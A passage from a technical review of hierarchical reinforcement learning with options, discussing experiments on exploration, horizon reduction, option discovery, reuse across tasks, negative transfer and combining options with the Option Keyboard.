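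The two-level planner needed fewer iterations than the flat one but more backups, because it had to build models for dozens of subgoals to solve one problem. Reusing the same options for many problems might make up for the extra backups. With random moves, the compositional planner used only about a third fewer backups than the flat planner. Each of its backups also takes more computation, as Silver and Ciosek point out, because it updates a whole distribution over end states instead of a single value. For 12 discs, that distribution can have up to 531,441 entries.

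The experiment supports the claim that options can shorten the path that value information has to travel, but the path became much shorter only when options could build on other options. The planner also had an exact model of the puzzle and a good list of subgoals from the start, which an agent that has to learn from experience does not have.

### How options can make exploration worse

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, used the four-room grid where Sutton and colleagues had found large benefits from hallway options. In their version, the agent starts in the upper-left room and receives a reward only at a goal near the lower-right corner. Besides its four primitive actions, the agent has four correct options, each leading to one of the doorways from anywhere else in the grid. They averaged each learning curve over 50 runs.

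The agent that had these options from the beginning learned more slowly than the flat agent. Before it has found the reward, the agent has no reason to prefer one choice to another, so about half of its choices are options, and each of those takes it back to a doorway. Every doorway is at least five steps from the goal, so the agent has to choose at least five primitive moves in a row to get there. It chooses five in a row only about 3% of the time, and the moves also have to go in the right direction.

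Jong and colleagues found two changes that each made the same options helpful. The first was to withhold the options for the first 20 episodes, by which time the agent had a rough idea of where the reward was. The second was to make the options available from the start, except in the room with the goal. This second change amounts to choosing better initiation sets, but the designer has to know where the goal is.

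Jong and colleagues also questioned earlier evidence in favour of options. Many methods for discovering options learned the option policies by experience replay, in which the agent stores its past steps and reuses them to update its estimates. In their experiment, one agent used replay after 20 episodes to learn four doorway options. Another created no options and used the same number of updates to replay its experience in reverse order. Both improved by the same amount. Value information had to travel a long way in this task, and reverse replay spread it as well as options did.

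A further experiment used optimistic initial values, which make an agent try every action until experience shows that it is worse than the alternatives. A flat agent, an agent that learned its options along the way and an agent with perfect options all learned at the same speed. The agent with perfect options had one that led straight to the goal, but this didn't speed up learning because the agent still had to try all the bad actions often enough to rule them out.

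Options helped when they replaced primitive actions. An agent limited to options outside the goal's room and to primitive actions inside it made decisions in fewer than 30 states instead of 104, and it learned quickly. The horizon argument depends on options reducing the number of decisions. An agent that keeps all its primitive actions can make fewer decisions, but it has more choices to evaluate each time.

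### How much of the gain is exploration?

By the late 2010s, hierarchical agents could solve simulated robot tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to find out why. They noted that existing proofs of faster learning assumed near-optimal options, which agents seldom have.

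In the four tasks, a four-legged robot has to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, push a small block to a target, or push the block to a target in a maze. The main hierarchical agent, HIRO, has a high-level policy that sets a new target position every ten steps and a low-level policy rewarded for moving towards it. In this report's terms, the low-level policy is a goal-conditioned family of options that all last ten steps. Each agent trained for up to 10 million steps, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

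They first varied the ten-step interval separately for training and for collecting experience. Any training interval longer than one step worked about equally well, while longer intervals for collecting experience tended to help on three of the four tasks.

They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. It drew 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and 70% from its own, so it benefited from HIRO's exploration without using a hierarchy. If HIRO succeeded because it had better actions to learn about, the shadow agent should have fallen behind. With three-step returns, it performed about as well as HIRO on every task except the corridor, where it did slightly worse. A flat agent that used multi-step returns but had to explore for itself made almost no progress, so multi-step returns alone were not enough.

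Nachum and colleagues also built two flat methods that stick with one course of action for longer when exploring. Explore & Exploit switches at intervals between a policy trained on the task's reward and one that walks towards random positions. Switching Ensemble trains five policies on the task's reward and switches among them at random. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse at pushing the block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse at moving the obstacle.

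Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit in these tasks came from exploration. This supports the claim that committing to a behaviour for many steps helps an agent find rewards, but it weakens the claim that values are easier to learn over options, since multi-step returns provided most of the improvement in learning values.

The two exploration methods are "flat" only in the sense that they have no high-level policy. They still follow one behaviour for several steps before switching, and walking towards a random position for a while is very close to running an option chosen at random. The experiment shows that these tasks did not require a learned rule for choosing among behaviours, but that long-lasting behaviours still mattered. Nachum and colleagues tested only hierarchies with fixed intervals and did not look at transfer between tasks.

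Some evidence suggests that hierarchy helps with more than exploration. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares hierarchical and flat agents on problems small enough to store every value in a table. Hierarchical agents generally did better even when a flat policy generated the training data, although the advantage seemed to shrink as the hierarchy gained more levels. Hierarchical agents also needed much more memory, because each level kept a separate policy for every state.

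### Long horizons without exploration

Offline reinforcement learning can separate the two explanations. An offline agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so a hierarchy cannot help it by improving exploration. If options still help, the benefit must come from learning or from acting.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, ran such tests with up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. In one task, a simulated robot arm must rearrange eight cubes. In two others, it solves a puzzle by pressing buttons on a grid, and in the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. The researchers removed other difficulties as far as they could, for example by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and using data that covered the skills the tasks require.

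None of the four standard flat methods solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. More data often made little difference. A much larger network with 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train, didn't help much either. On tasks with two cubes or a smaller button puzzle, the same methods generally improved with more data, so the recordings did contain what the agents needed.

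Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the long horizon, partly because errors accumulate over it. Two of the four methods train each value estimate to match the reward plus the next estimate, so any error in the next estimate carries over to the one before it. To isolate this effect, they built an artificial task like a combination lock. The agent moves through a fixed sequence of states, each with one correct action out of two, and any mistake sends it back to the beginning.

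One experiment compared agents trained with one-step and 64-step returns on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. On the longest lock, information from the goal passes through about 4,096 successive estimates with one-step returns, but only about 64 with 64-step returns. Both agents matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's values were much further from the true ones, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew. Within a single episode, the errors increased with distance from the goal. A larger network and slower learning did little to help. This is direct evidence that errors add up over long tasks, although the remedy was a multi-step return and not an option.

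On the robot tasks, Park and colleagues then shortened the horizon in two ways. Multi-step returns reduced the number of successive value estimates in a flat agent and improved results on many tasks. A hierarchical policy simplified what the agent had to learn about acting. Its high level chooses a nearby subgoal and its low level chooses the primitive actions to reach it, so neither has to work out directly the right movement for a distant goal. This helped on a different set of tasks, and with eight cubes the agents struggled to succeed even occasionally without the hierarchy.

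Their method, SHARSA, does both. The high-level policy learns from the recordings which states the agent tends to reach a fixed number of steps later on the way to a goal. It proposes several of these as subgoals, and a value function trained with multi-step returns picks the best. The low-level policy imitates the recorded actions that lead to a given subgoal. Only SHARSA and a variant of it achieved more than trivial success on all four tasks.

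In the eight-cube task, flat agents had a billion steps of good data and still failed, which suggests that hierarchy does more than help agents explore. Nachum and colleagues had earlier found that a flat agent could do nearly as well as a hierarchical one if it had good data and multi-step returns. The two results are compatible because the later tasks were longer and required agents to reach many different goals. Dividing up the policy may matter only when the behaviour is too complicated for a flat policy to learn.

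But SHARSA's success does not quite show that chains of options work, because the published agent chooses a new subgoal at every time step instead of committing to one. It gets the shorter horizon in learning without running any option to termination. No method mastered all four tasks, and adding data did not always improve SHARSA's results. Multi-step returns also assume that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches. Park and colleagues say that a two-level hierarchy reduces the accumulation of errors but does not eliminate it, and they leave open how to extend the approach to horizons of any length.

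### Options discovered during play

In most of these experiments, designers chose the options or the kind of subgoal. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) present Wayfarer, an agent that discovers its options from the screen while it learns to play. They tested it on ten Atari games known for sparse rewards or long delays between actions and their consequences.

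One of Wayfarer's neural networks learns five features of the game that change slowly as the agent plays. In a game with several rooms, such a feature might change little within a room but a lot when the agent goes through a door. Each feature defines two options, one rewarded for increasing it and the other for decreasing it. This gives the agent directions to travel in before it has scored any points. The network also learns to predict the agent's actions, which makes the features less likely to track things the agent can't influence, such as passing traffic. A second network learns the ten options, and a third learns when to use them and when to use the 18 primitive actions.

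Lintunen and Machado trained the agent five times on each game. They compared it with IQN and Rainbow, two well-known flat agents whose components it builds on, and with DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises on imagined play. These are the median scores across runs for six of the games:

| Game | Human | Wayfarer | DreamerV3 | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 5,108 | 2,524 | 0 | 0 |
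| Private Eye | 69,571 | 40,468 | 39,990 | 172 | 100 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 1,625 | 0 | 692 | 0 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 1,870 | 5,859 | 1,867 | 2,111 |
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 5,168 | 33,864 | 18,866 | 17,143 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −29,730 | −29,924 | −16,085 | −14,734 |

Wayfarer did best in games where the agent must travel a long way before it scores. In Private Eye, reaching an important item takes about 600 correct primitive decisions in a row. After 6% of its training, Wayfarer had an option that could reach it when the researchers prevented the option from stopping. But Wayfarer did poorly in Beam Rider, a shooting game, and in Skiing it scored lower than random play, which averages about −17,100. Across all ten games, it clearly outperformed the two flat agents and roughly matched DreamerV3.

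The scores for the other agents come from earlier runs. IQN and Rainbow played under somewhat different settings, which Lintunen and Machado think may have favoured those two agents. Comparing Wayfarer with a separately tuned version that has no options is therefore a better test of the options. The researchers ran this comparison three times per game, with half the usual training. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the options raised the median score by a factor of 2.51 but the mean by a factor of only 1.21, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how the scores are averaged across games.

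Discovering the options took a lot of training. Each full run used 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play, and the agent trained three networks throughout. Lintunen and Machado do not report the computing time.

Wayfarer's options are also much shorter than the 50-step options in the corridor example. During play, a running option stops with probability 0.2 at each step, so it lasts five steps on average, which reduces the 600 decisions in Private Eye to about 120. Fewer than one in 50,000 options would last 50 steps. The agent also updates an option's value using a three-step return, whether or not the option is still running, instead of updating it from the state in which the option ends. Its value updates therefore don't make the long jumps that the horizon argument describes.

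Lintunen and Machado argue that the options nevertheless help the agent work out which of its decisions led to a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent tends to prefer options in rooms it has recently discovered and primitive actions in familiar ones. To test the idea, they built a version that used options only for random exploration and never learned their values. This version was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall. Part of the difference came from a change in how the agent explored. When both versions explored the same way, learning option values seemed to improve overall results only slightly.

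## Reusability: what carries over to a new task

Wayfarer learns new options for every game, so the options have only one game in which to make up for the training needed to discover them. An agent that faces a series of related tasks could discover its options once and reuse them across those tasks.

### How many tasks it takes to break even

Suppose that discovering a set of options costs D training steps. After that, an agent with the options needs H steps to learn each task, while a flat agent needs F. After n tasks, the flat agent has used nF steps and the other has used D + nH. The options have paid for themselves once

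$$n > \frac{D}{F-H}$$

If D is 1,000,000, F is 200,000 and H is 40,000, the right-hand side is 6.25, so reuse saves steps overall from the seventh task on. After six tasks, the agent with options has used 1,240,000 steps and the flat agent 1,200,000. After seven, the totals are 1,280,000 and 1,400,000.

The answer depends heavily on how much the options help. If they only shorten a task to 150,000 steps, the agent needs 20 tasks to make up the steps it spent learning them. Some tasks may be unrelated to the options, which can then slow the agent down. Researchers call it negative transfer when earlier learning makes a new task harder than it would be from scratch. Suppose that half the tasks suit the options and that each of the others takes 240,000 steps instead of 200,000. The average saving falls from 160,000 steps to 60,000, and reuse produces a net saving only from the seventeenth task.

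The rule counts only training steps, not computing time, the designer's work or any difference in how well the agents perform after learning. D can be very small if the options are a by-product of tasks the agent had to learn anyway.

### Which parts of an option carry over

An option has several parts, and a change in the task may spoil some of them and leave the others intact. Suppose the taxi has learned Navigate(B), along with a model of how long the trip takes and what it costs:

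| What changes | Policy | Model | Start and stop conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move uses twice as much fuel | still takes the best route | costs are wrong, end state and duration are right | still correct |
| Every move takes twice as long | still takes the best route | durations are wrong | still correct |
| A new wall blocks a road | fails from some squares | wrong for those squares | the taxi may have to exclude those squares from the initiation set |
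| A van with different controls replaces the taxi | needs relearning | still correct if the van drives the same routes at the same speed | still correct |

An error in the model matters even if the policy still works. If Get takes four time steps instead of two, its transition model should put a weight of about 0.66 on the end state instead of 0.81. A planner that uses the old weight will overestimate the value of every plan that begins with Get.

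The last row shows the opposite case. The agent has to relearn how to drive, but the option's endpoint, B, carries over and gives it a goal to practise reaching.

In a new city with a different map, these parts may all fail, because they refer to squares on the old map. The agent's representation, meaning the features it uses to describe its situation, can still carry over. A feature such as "there is a wall directly ahead" makes sense in any city.

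### Agent-centred options

Konidaris and Barto (2007), in *Building Portable Options*, proposed that agents learn options from features that exist in every task and always mean the same thing. They call the space of these features agent-space, and they call the description of a particular task problem-space. A robot's sensor readings are a natural choice for agent-space. For example, a robot could learn to go through a doorway using its distance sensors, then do the same in a building for which it has no coordinates.

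The robot still needs problem-space to decide where to go. Two doorways can give the same sensor readings even when one leads to the goal and the other to a cupboard, so agent-space usually isn't Markov for the whole task. The high-level policy therefore chooses options using the full state, while each option uses only the agent-centred features.

The termination condition has to carry over as well. If the robot learned to open doors in a building where they were all blue, and its termination condition checks for an open blue door, the robot won't recognise that it has opened a red one.

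Agent-centred options are also harder to plan with. An option such as "walk through the door you are facing" can run in many places because it doesn't depend on the agent's location, but for the same reason the planner can't work out from its description where the agent will end up. James, Rosman and Konidaris, in *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning*, deal with this by dividing the planner's knowledge in two. The agent learns symbols and operators that describe, from its own point of view, when each option can run and what it changes. It reuses these in every task and adds only what is specific to the new one, such as which room lies behind each door. They prove that the two together are sufficient for planning. In two domains, the agent needed fewer samples to build a representation of a new task.

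Other kinds of knowledge can carry over through shared features. Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012) showed that an agent can learn a portable shaping function, which adds hints to the reward about which situations are promising. This helps the agent learn a new task even if none of its old policies fit.

### Subgoals that ignore most of the state

Konidaris and Barto's approach depends on suitable agent-centred features. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) presents an agent that works out for itself what each option should ignore.

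One criticism of most methods for discovering options is that they reward the option for recreating an entire state. Suppose a robot should learn to pick up a cup from a table with ten other objects, each of which can be in one of two places. The robot can be holding the cup in 1,024 different states, and such a method treats each of them as a separate subgoal.

As it explores, the agent gives each thing it sees a novelty score of roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has seen it. The score is 1 for a first sighting and 0.1 after a hundred. When the score jumps, the agent compares the novel image with familiar ones from around the same time to find the cause. In simple environments, it replaces one object at a time in the novel image with its counterpart from a familiar one. If the score drops by more than 0.1, the agent treats that object as a cause of the jump. For Atari games,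 where objects may matter only in combination, the agent instead estimates Shapley values, which divide the jump among the features according to how much each one adds on average.

The agent then creates an option whose subgoal is to recreate only the features that mattered. One option it discovered in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge required only that the player be in a certain part of the screen, so the agent could use it in several rooms with different layouts and enemies. The median subgoal in this game matched about 71 states.

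Bagaria and colleagues tested the agent on a maze with a locked door, Montezuma's Revenge, and an image-based version of Taxi with a 10-by-10 grid. In all three, its final score, averaged over five runs, was higher than those of two flat agents and a hierarchical agent whose subgoals had to match the whole image.

This comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of ignoring irrelevant features, because the agent with whole-image subgoals may also have discovered worse ones. An agent explores for new subgoals only after it has reached an old one. Bagaria and colleagues therefore gave both hierarchical agents the same set of novel images from Montezuma's Revenge and let each construct its own subgoals from them. Over four runs, the whole-image agent scored 0 and the other scored about 1,100. Bagaria and colleagues think that whole-image subgoals are such small targets that the agent seldom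 reaches them, and so has little to learn from.

A score of 1,100 is modest for this game, in which Wayfarer's median was 5,108 under different training conditions. The agent also relied on existing image-processing tools to divide the screen into objects, including a pretrained model for the Atari game. Some of its options were useless because their subgoals involved things the agent couldn't control, such as the positions of enemies. The experiments tested reuse in new rooms and situations within one game, but not whether any of the options would help in a different game.

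### Which distinctions an option should keep

An option can also ignore too much. On the bumpy street, a Navigate(B) that ignored the passenger was easy to reuse but sometimes took a worse route. Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, set out three requirements for what an option should represent:

- It should describe the outcome of a stretch of behaviour, and not the exact movements that led to it.
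- It should preserve every distinction that the agent needs in order to act optimally.
- It should discard all other distinctions.

For the second requirement they give an exact condition. Let φ(s,g) be the option that stands for "get from state s to target g", and let A*(s,g) be the set of best primitive actions for doing so. Then φ keeps enough information if, for any two targets g and g′ within the option's range,

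$$\varphi(s,g) = \varphi(s,g') \;\Rightarrow\; A^*(s,g) = A^*(s,g')$$

Two targets may share an option only if they require the same primitive actions from where the agent is now. A robot at a junction needs different options for a point two metres ahead and a point two metres to the left. But "two metres ahead" can be the same option in every corridor, so what the robot learns about walking in one corridor helps it in the others.

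Wibault and colleagues' method, QSO, trains a neural network to turn pairs of states into options, using two value functions. The low-level value function estimates how good each primitive action is for a given option. It cannot be accurate if one option represents targets that require different actions, so training pushes the network to give such targets different options. The high-level value function estimates how good each option is for reaching the final goal. Distinctions that don't affect this value do little to improve its estimates, so training tends to remove them. Wibault and colleagues prove that exact low-level values guarantee the second requirement. The third is only a tendency, which they check by experiment.

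They tested QSO on 11 offline tasks with simulated robots and puzzles, running each method four times. Its average success rate was 54%, compared with 49% for the next best method, a variant of Park and colleagues' SHARSA. The more informative comparison is with an agent they built that differs from QSO only in using whole target states as options. That agent averaged 47%.

Most of the seven-point difference comes from one task, in which a humanoid walks through a giant maze. QSO succeeded there 90% of the time and the whole-state agent 44%. Without this task, QSO averages 50% and the whole-state agent 47%. QSO did better on seven of the 11 tasks, worse on three and equally well on one, so discarding distinctions seems to help a lot in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

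Wibault and colleagues also switched off each value function's influence on the options in turn. With an ant-like robot in a giant maze, the full method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 38% when only the low-level values shaped the options. When moving two cubes with a robot arm, the full method scored 70%, compared with 47% when only the high-level values shaped them. The maze task apparently needed options that merge similar behaviour in different places, while the cube task needed options that keep fine details apart.

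Like SHARSA, QSO chooses a new option at every time step. When it had to keep each option for 13 steps, its success rate with the cubes dropped from 70% to 14%. It therefore learns something closer to a reusable way of describing short-term goals than to a set of behaviours that an agent can start and leave to run. All the test goals came from the same environments as the recorded data, so the experiments show that experience carries over between places, but do not show whether it carries over to a new environment.

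### What theory says about a series of tasks

In *PAC-inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Brunskill and Li (2014) gave the first formal analysis of how options affect sample complexity, which is roughly the number of steps on which an agent acts noticeably worse than the best policy before it has learned the task. They worked out how much options can reduce this number for an agent facing a series of tasks, and used the result to design a method for discovering options.

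Bounds of this kind usually grow with the number of state-choice pairs, since the agent has to try each choice in each state. In Jong and colleagues' four-room grid, which has 104 states and four primitive actions, a flat agent has 416 pairs to learn about. Adding four doorway options roughly doubles this to 830. The agent whose options replaced its primitive actions outside the goal's room had fewer than 120, which may help explain why it learned quickly. These counts suggest that reusing options lowers H in the break-even rule if the options reduce the number of pairs the agent has to try in each new task.

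### Options extracted from trained networks

An agent that has already learned several tasks may not need a separate stage for discovering options. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) extracted options from networks that had learned ordinary flat policies.

Alikhasi and Lelis used networks with ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron is off when its input is negative, outputting zero, and on when its input is positive, passing the input on unchanged. Fixing some of the neurons off or on leaves a simpler policy, which the full network follows only in some situations. With d neurons in a single hidden layer, each neuron can be fixed off, fixed on or left free, so there are 3^d such sub-policies. Six neurons give 729, and 20 give about 3.5 billion, which is why Alikhasi and Lelis used very small networks.

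They turned each sub-policy into options by running it for a fixed number of steps, with a separate option for every possible length. The next problem was to decide which of these options were worth keeping. They used a measure called the Levin loss, which estimates how many steps an agent that chooses at random would need before it happened to follow a known solution. If the solution has T steps, and the agent has A primitive actions and m options, the loss is

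$$L = T \times (A+m)^{M}$$

where M is the smallest number of decisions that produces the solution. A new option increases A + m, because the agent has one more choice at every decision. It can also reduce M, if it covers several steps of the solution at once. The option is worth adding if the second effect outweighs the first.

Alikhasi and Lelis extracted options from the policies for some tasks and selected them by how much they shortened the solutions to other tasks. If options were judged on the task they came from, the best one would be the complete solution to that task, which is unlikely to help with any other.

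In one experiment, agents learned three small mazes with a single wall, then moved on to a larger grid of four rooms. The researchers ran every agent 24 times on each of three versions of the larger task. In the hardest version, the start and goal were in non-adjacent rooms, and only the agent with the extracted options learned an optimal policy. In one episode, it made 10 decisions instead of 39. An agent whose options came from the complete, undecomposed networks did worse on this version, so the useful behaviour seems to have been in parts of the old policies.

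Every option can start anywhere, so the method does not learn initiation sets. It also assumes that the old and new tasks are similar. Its search over all sub-policies is infeasible for large networks.

### Old options in new situations

*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentOWL, an agent that also learns to predict what its options do. AgentOWL receives a list of goals in order of difficulty and learns an option for each. Later options can call earlier ones. Every new option gives the agent one more choice to consider, so before trying options in the environment, it plans with a model to rule out those that are unlikely to help.

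The model describes a state mainly by which goals it satisfies. It consists of short programs, written by a language model, that predict what will be true when an option ends. The agent adjusts each program's weight to fit its experience. The agent initially assumes that an option achieves its own goal and leaves the others unchanged, which lets it learn from little data.

On three Atari games and a block-stacking task, AgentOWL usually mastered more options than the agents without a model in the same number of environment steps, though some flat agents were ahead early on. An option counted as mastered if it succeeded in more than 50% of recent attempts, a threshold that would be too low for long chains of options.

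Two further experiments test reuse directly. In the game Private Eye, AgentOWL had mastered three goals from the usual starting position. When the researchers moved the start, its success rates fell to 2%, 1% and 26%. They then gave it one new option, which travelled from the new starting position back to the old one, and it reached all three goals in every one of 100 attempts. The old options had failed because the new start was outside the states from which they could succeed. The researchers describe this as generalising without additional training, which is true of the old options, but the agent still had to learn the new one.

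In the other experiment, a robot arm had to put a red block on a green one. Each block could start in one of four places, which gives 16 layouts, and the agents trained on 15 of them. On the remaining layout, a flat agent's success rate dropped from 96% to 73%, while AgentOWL succeeded every time. AgentOWL had one option for lifting the red block, which must handle that block's four positions, and another for placing it on the green block, which must handle the green block's four. That makes eight cases instead of 16. With ten positions for each block, there would be 20 cases instead of 100. The result is encouraging, but it rests on a single held-out layout and a task that divides neatly into two parts.

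### Negative transfer and how people handle it

In Alikhasi and Lelis's experiments, one baseline agent began each new task with the network it had trained on the previous one. This agent had trouble in the four rooms, which the researchers attribute to differences between the tasks. The old network was already biased toward certain actions, and where those were wrong, the agent had to unlearn them first.

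Options can reduce this kind of negative transfer because the agent can leave an unsuitable option unused and keep it unchanged for later. But the agent still has to find out that the option is unsuitable, and until then it spends attempts on that option that could have gone to something better, as happened with the doorway options in Jong and colleagues' grid.

Psychologists have studied how people deal with the same problem. *Credit assignment in hierarchical option transfer* (2022) notes that artificial agents often need millions of examples to adapt to new rewards in a complex environment, while people need far fewer. People may need fewer because they store what they learn in reusable parts.

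Xia and Collins (2021), in *Temporal and state abstractions for efficient learning, transfer and composition in humans*, tested transfer in four experiments using a task that required several choices in a row. People carried over what they had learned at more than one level, from simple responses to longer sequences. Flat learning models couldn't reproduce this pattern, and neither could hierarchical models without behaviours that last several steps. A model based on options could, if it also allowed people to recognise which context they were in. In this model, people try their old options in a new context and create new ones if those don't fit.

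Transfer did not always help. A poster on this work, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning enables flexible transfer in humans* (Xia and Collins, 2019), reported negative transfer at the first stage of one of the test blocks. In the 2022 study, two groups, of 124 and 104 people, learned a set of options and then entered a context that required a new one, which caused different amounts of negative transfer in the two groups. When they returned to the old contexts, both groups used their old options without any sign of damage, however similar the new option was. People seem to have stored the new behaviour separately instead of overwriting the old one.

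These results show that options describe human behaviour in such tasks better than the alternatives the researchers tried, but not that the brain stores options as the mathematical triple. For artificial agents, they suggest that creating a new option is safer than retraining an old one when the context changes, although an agent that does this for long enough will end up with a very large library of options.

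### When the library gets too large

The Levin loss shows how a large library can cancel out the benefit of good options. With three primitive actions, a flat agent choosing at random would find the exact 39-decision solution from the four rooms about once in 3³⁹ attempts, or once in 4 × 10¹⁸. If a library of five options reduces the solution to 10 decisions, this becomes once in 8¹⁰, or about once in a billion. But if the agent keeps adding options that don't help with this task until it has 70 in total, it would find the solution once in 73¹⁰ attempts, which is slightly less often than with no options at all.

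A real agent stops choosing at random once it has learned something, so the loss applies mainly to the beginning of learning. But this is also when a reused library is supposed to help most. Every useless option adds a little to H in the break-even rule.

In *The Paradox of Choice*, Nica, Khetarpal and Precup (2022) identified settings in which an agent learned faster and performed better with fewer but more meaningful options. Their agent learns which options are worth considering in each state and ignores the rest. In the example above, an agent with 70 options that considered only the right five in each state would again succeed once in a billion attempts. A good initiation set has the same effect, which is one reason letting every option start anywhere becomes a problem as the library grows.

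An alternative is to store fewer options in the first place. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai and colleagues (2019) looked for the smallest set of options that lets a planner finish within a given number of sweeps. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve all large cases in a reasonable time, even when every action has a predictable result. Alikhasi and Lelis's selection problem is also NP-hard, and both groups settled for approximations. Alikhasi and Lelis, for example, repeatedly add whichever option reduces the loss most until none reduces it further. This can miss two options that are useful only together.

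Broader subgoals also keep the number of options down. Bagaria and colleagues' agent generally doesn't create an option for a novel state if it has just met, or is about to meet, one of its existing subgoals. In Montezuma's Revenge, its library grew quickly at first, then began to level off at around 200 options. An agent can also get more behaviours from a small library by blending options, as the Option Keyboard does.

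AgentOWL keeps a growing library manageable by using its model to rule out options, so it needs less interaction with the environment but more computation. Piriyakulkij and colleagues say that training still takes more computation with each added goal, and they assume fewer than 100 goals. They consider the tradeoff worthwhile only where computation is easier to obtain than data.

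## New behaviours from old options without retraining

An agent that runs one option at a time can only perform its existing behaviours in sequence. By blending options, a robot that can walk and can grasp might also pick something up while walking, without having practised the two together.

Blending the options' movements directly is risky. If one option grasps a cup from the left and another from the right, a robot that averages the two movements may drive its hand straight into the cup. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) therefore combines the options' goals and works out the movements from the combined goal.

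### An option as a reward signal

In this method, each option has its own reward signal, which determines its policy, termination condition and initiation set. The signal is a number after each step that measures progress on the option's task. The agent also has an extra action, "stop", which carries a bonus. The option's policy collects as much of the signal as possible, and the option stops once the bonus for stopping is larger than what the agent could collect by continuing. The initiation set excludes states in which the option would stop immediately.

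In the taxi problem, a signal of 1 for stopping at R and 0 for everything else produces Navigate(R). Because of discounting, the taxi does best by taking the shortest route to R and stopping there. The option can't start at R because the taxi would stop immediately.

Barreto and colleagues prove that such a signal exists for every option that acts and stops deterministically. Their proof doesn't cover Wayfarer's options, because those stop at random.

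To specify a new option, the agent forms a weighted sum of the signals it has, e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …. A positive weight means "seek this", zero means "ignore it" and a negative weight means "avoid it". The method's name comes from Richard Sutton's analogy of basic options as piano keys and combinations as chords. Acting on the new signal without first learning a policy for it is harder than specifying it.

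### Why adding the values fails

Adding up the options' value functions and taking the action with the highest total can lead to a poor choice. Suppose an agent has one option for collecting apples and another for collecting oranges, and a new task rewards both fruits equally. The agent stands in front of three doors. The left door leads to 10 apples and the right door to 10 oranges. The middle door leads to a tray of 8 apples and a tray of 8 oranges, but the agent can take only one tray.

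| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1, counting apples | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Option 2, counting oranges | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Option 1, counting all fruit | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Option 2, counting all fruit | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The middle door has the highest sum, 16, but the agent will get only 8 pieces of fruit there. The sum adds the 8 pieces the agent would get by following option 1 after the door to the 8 it would get by following option 2, and the agent can't follow both.

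The last two rows avoid this mistake by evaluating one policy at a time on the combined signal. This is generalised policy evaluation:

$$Q_e^{\pi_j}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_{e_i}^{\pi_j}(s,a)$$

Here $Q_{e_i}^{\pi_j}(s,a)$ is the amount of signal e_i the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy of option j. The formula also adds values, but they all assume the same future behaviour. For option 1, the middle door gives 8 apples and no oranges, so its value is 8.

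The agent then takes the action that scores best under any of the policies, which is generalised policy improvement:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_j Q_e^{\pi_j}(s,a)$$

In the example, the agent goes left or right and gets 10. If the values are exact, the resulting behaviour collects at least as much of the combined signal as any of the old options would.

The combined agent can also do something that none of the old options would do. If a fourth door leads to 6 apples and 6 oranges, option 1 alone would go left for 10 apples and option 2 alone would go right for 10 oranges. But when all fruit counts, the fourth door has a value of 12 under both options, so the combined agent chooses it.

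The resulting behaviour is not always optimal. Suppose that the 6 apples and 6 oranges are in a basket, that the room behind the fourth door also has a tray of 7 apples and a tray of 7 oranges, and that the agent can take only one of the three. Option 1 would take the tray of apples and option 2 the tray of oranges, so the fourth door is worth 7 under either option. The agent therefore chooses another door, worth 10, and misses the basket, worth 12. This happens because the method chooses the current action by assuming that the agent will follow one of its old policies afterwards.

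### Two tests of the keyboard

In Barreto and colleagues' first experiment, an agent moved around a 12-by-12 grid and picked up food containing one or both of two nutrients. Its stock of each nutrient fell at every step, and the reward for picking up more depended on the current stock. The agent had one basic option for each nutrient. One version of the agent could also choose combinations of the two options, with each weighted by −1, 0 or 1 but not both by 0.

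The usefulness of the basic options depended heavily on the rewards. When both nutrients became harmful above a certain stock, an agent with only the basic options did very poorly, because both options pick up food. The agent that could combine options about matched a flat agent in that case. It did at least as well as the flat agent in every scenario Barreto and colleagues tried, using the same keyboard each time. Training the keyboard took five million steps, although they think less than a tenth of this would have been enough.

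The second experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a target, which then moved. The robot had three basic options, which walked it for eight steps in fixed directions 120 degrees apart. A flat agent struggled because it needed a long run of lucky movements to reach the target. Using the three options made learning clearly faster, even counting the time needed to train them, and combining them improved the results much further. Players with more directions to choose from took longer to learn but ended up performing better.

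Barreto and colleagues also tried an existing method that adds value functions together. It did worse, and the robot seemed to make less progress in the intended directions. This is consistent with the fruit example, though it doesn't show that the same mistake caused the difference.

### What the keyboard needs in advance

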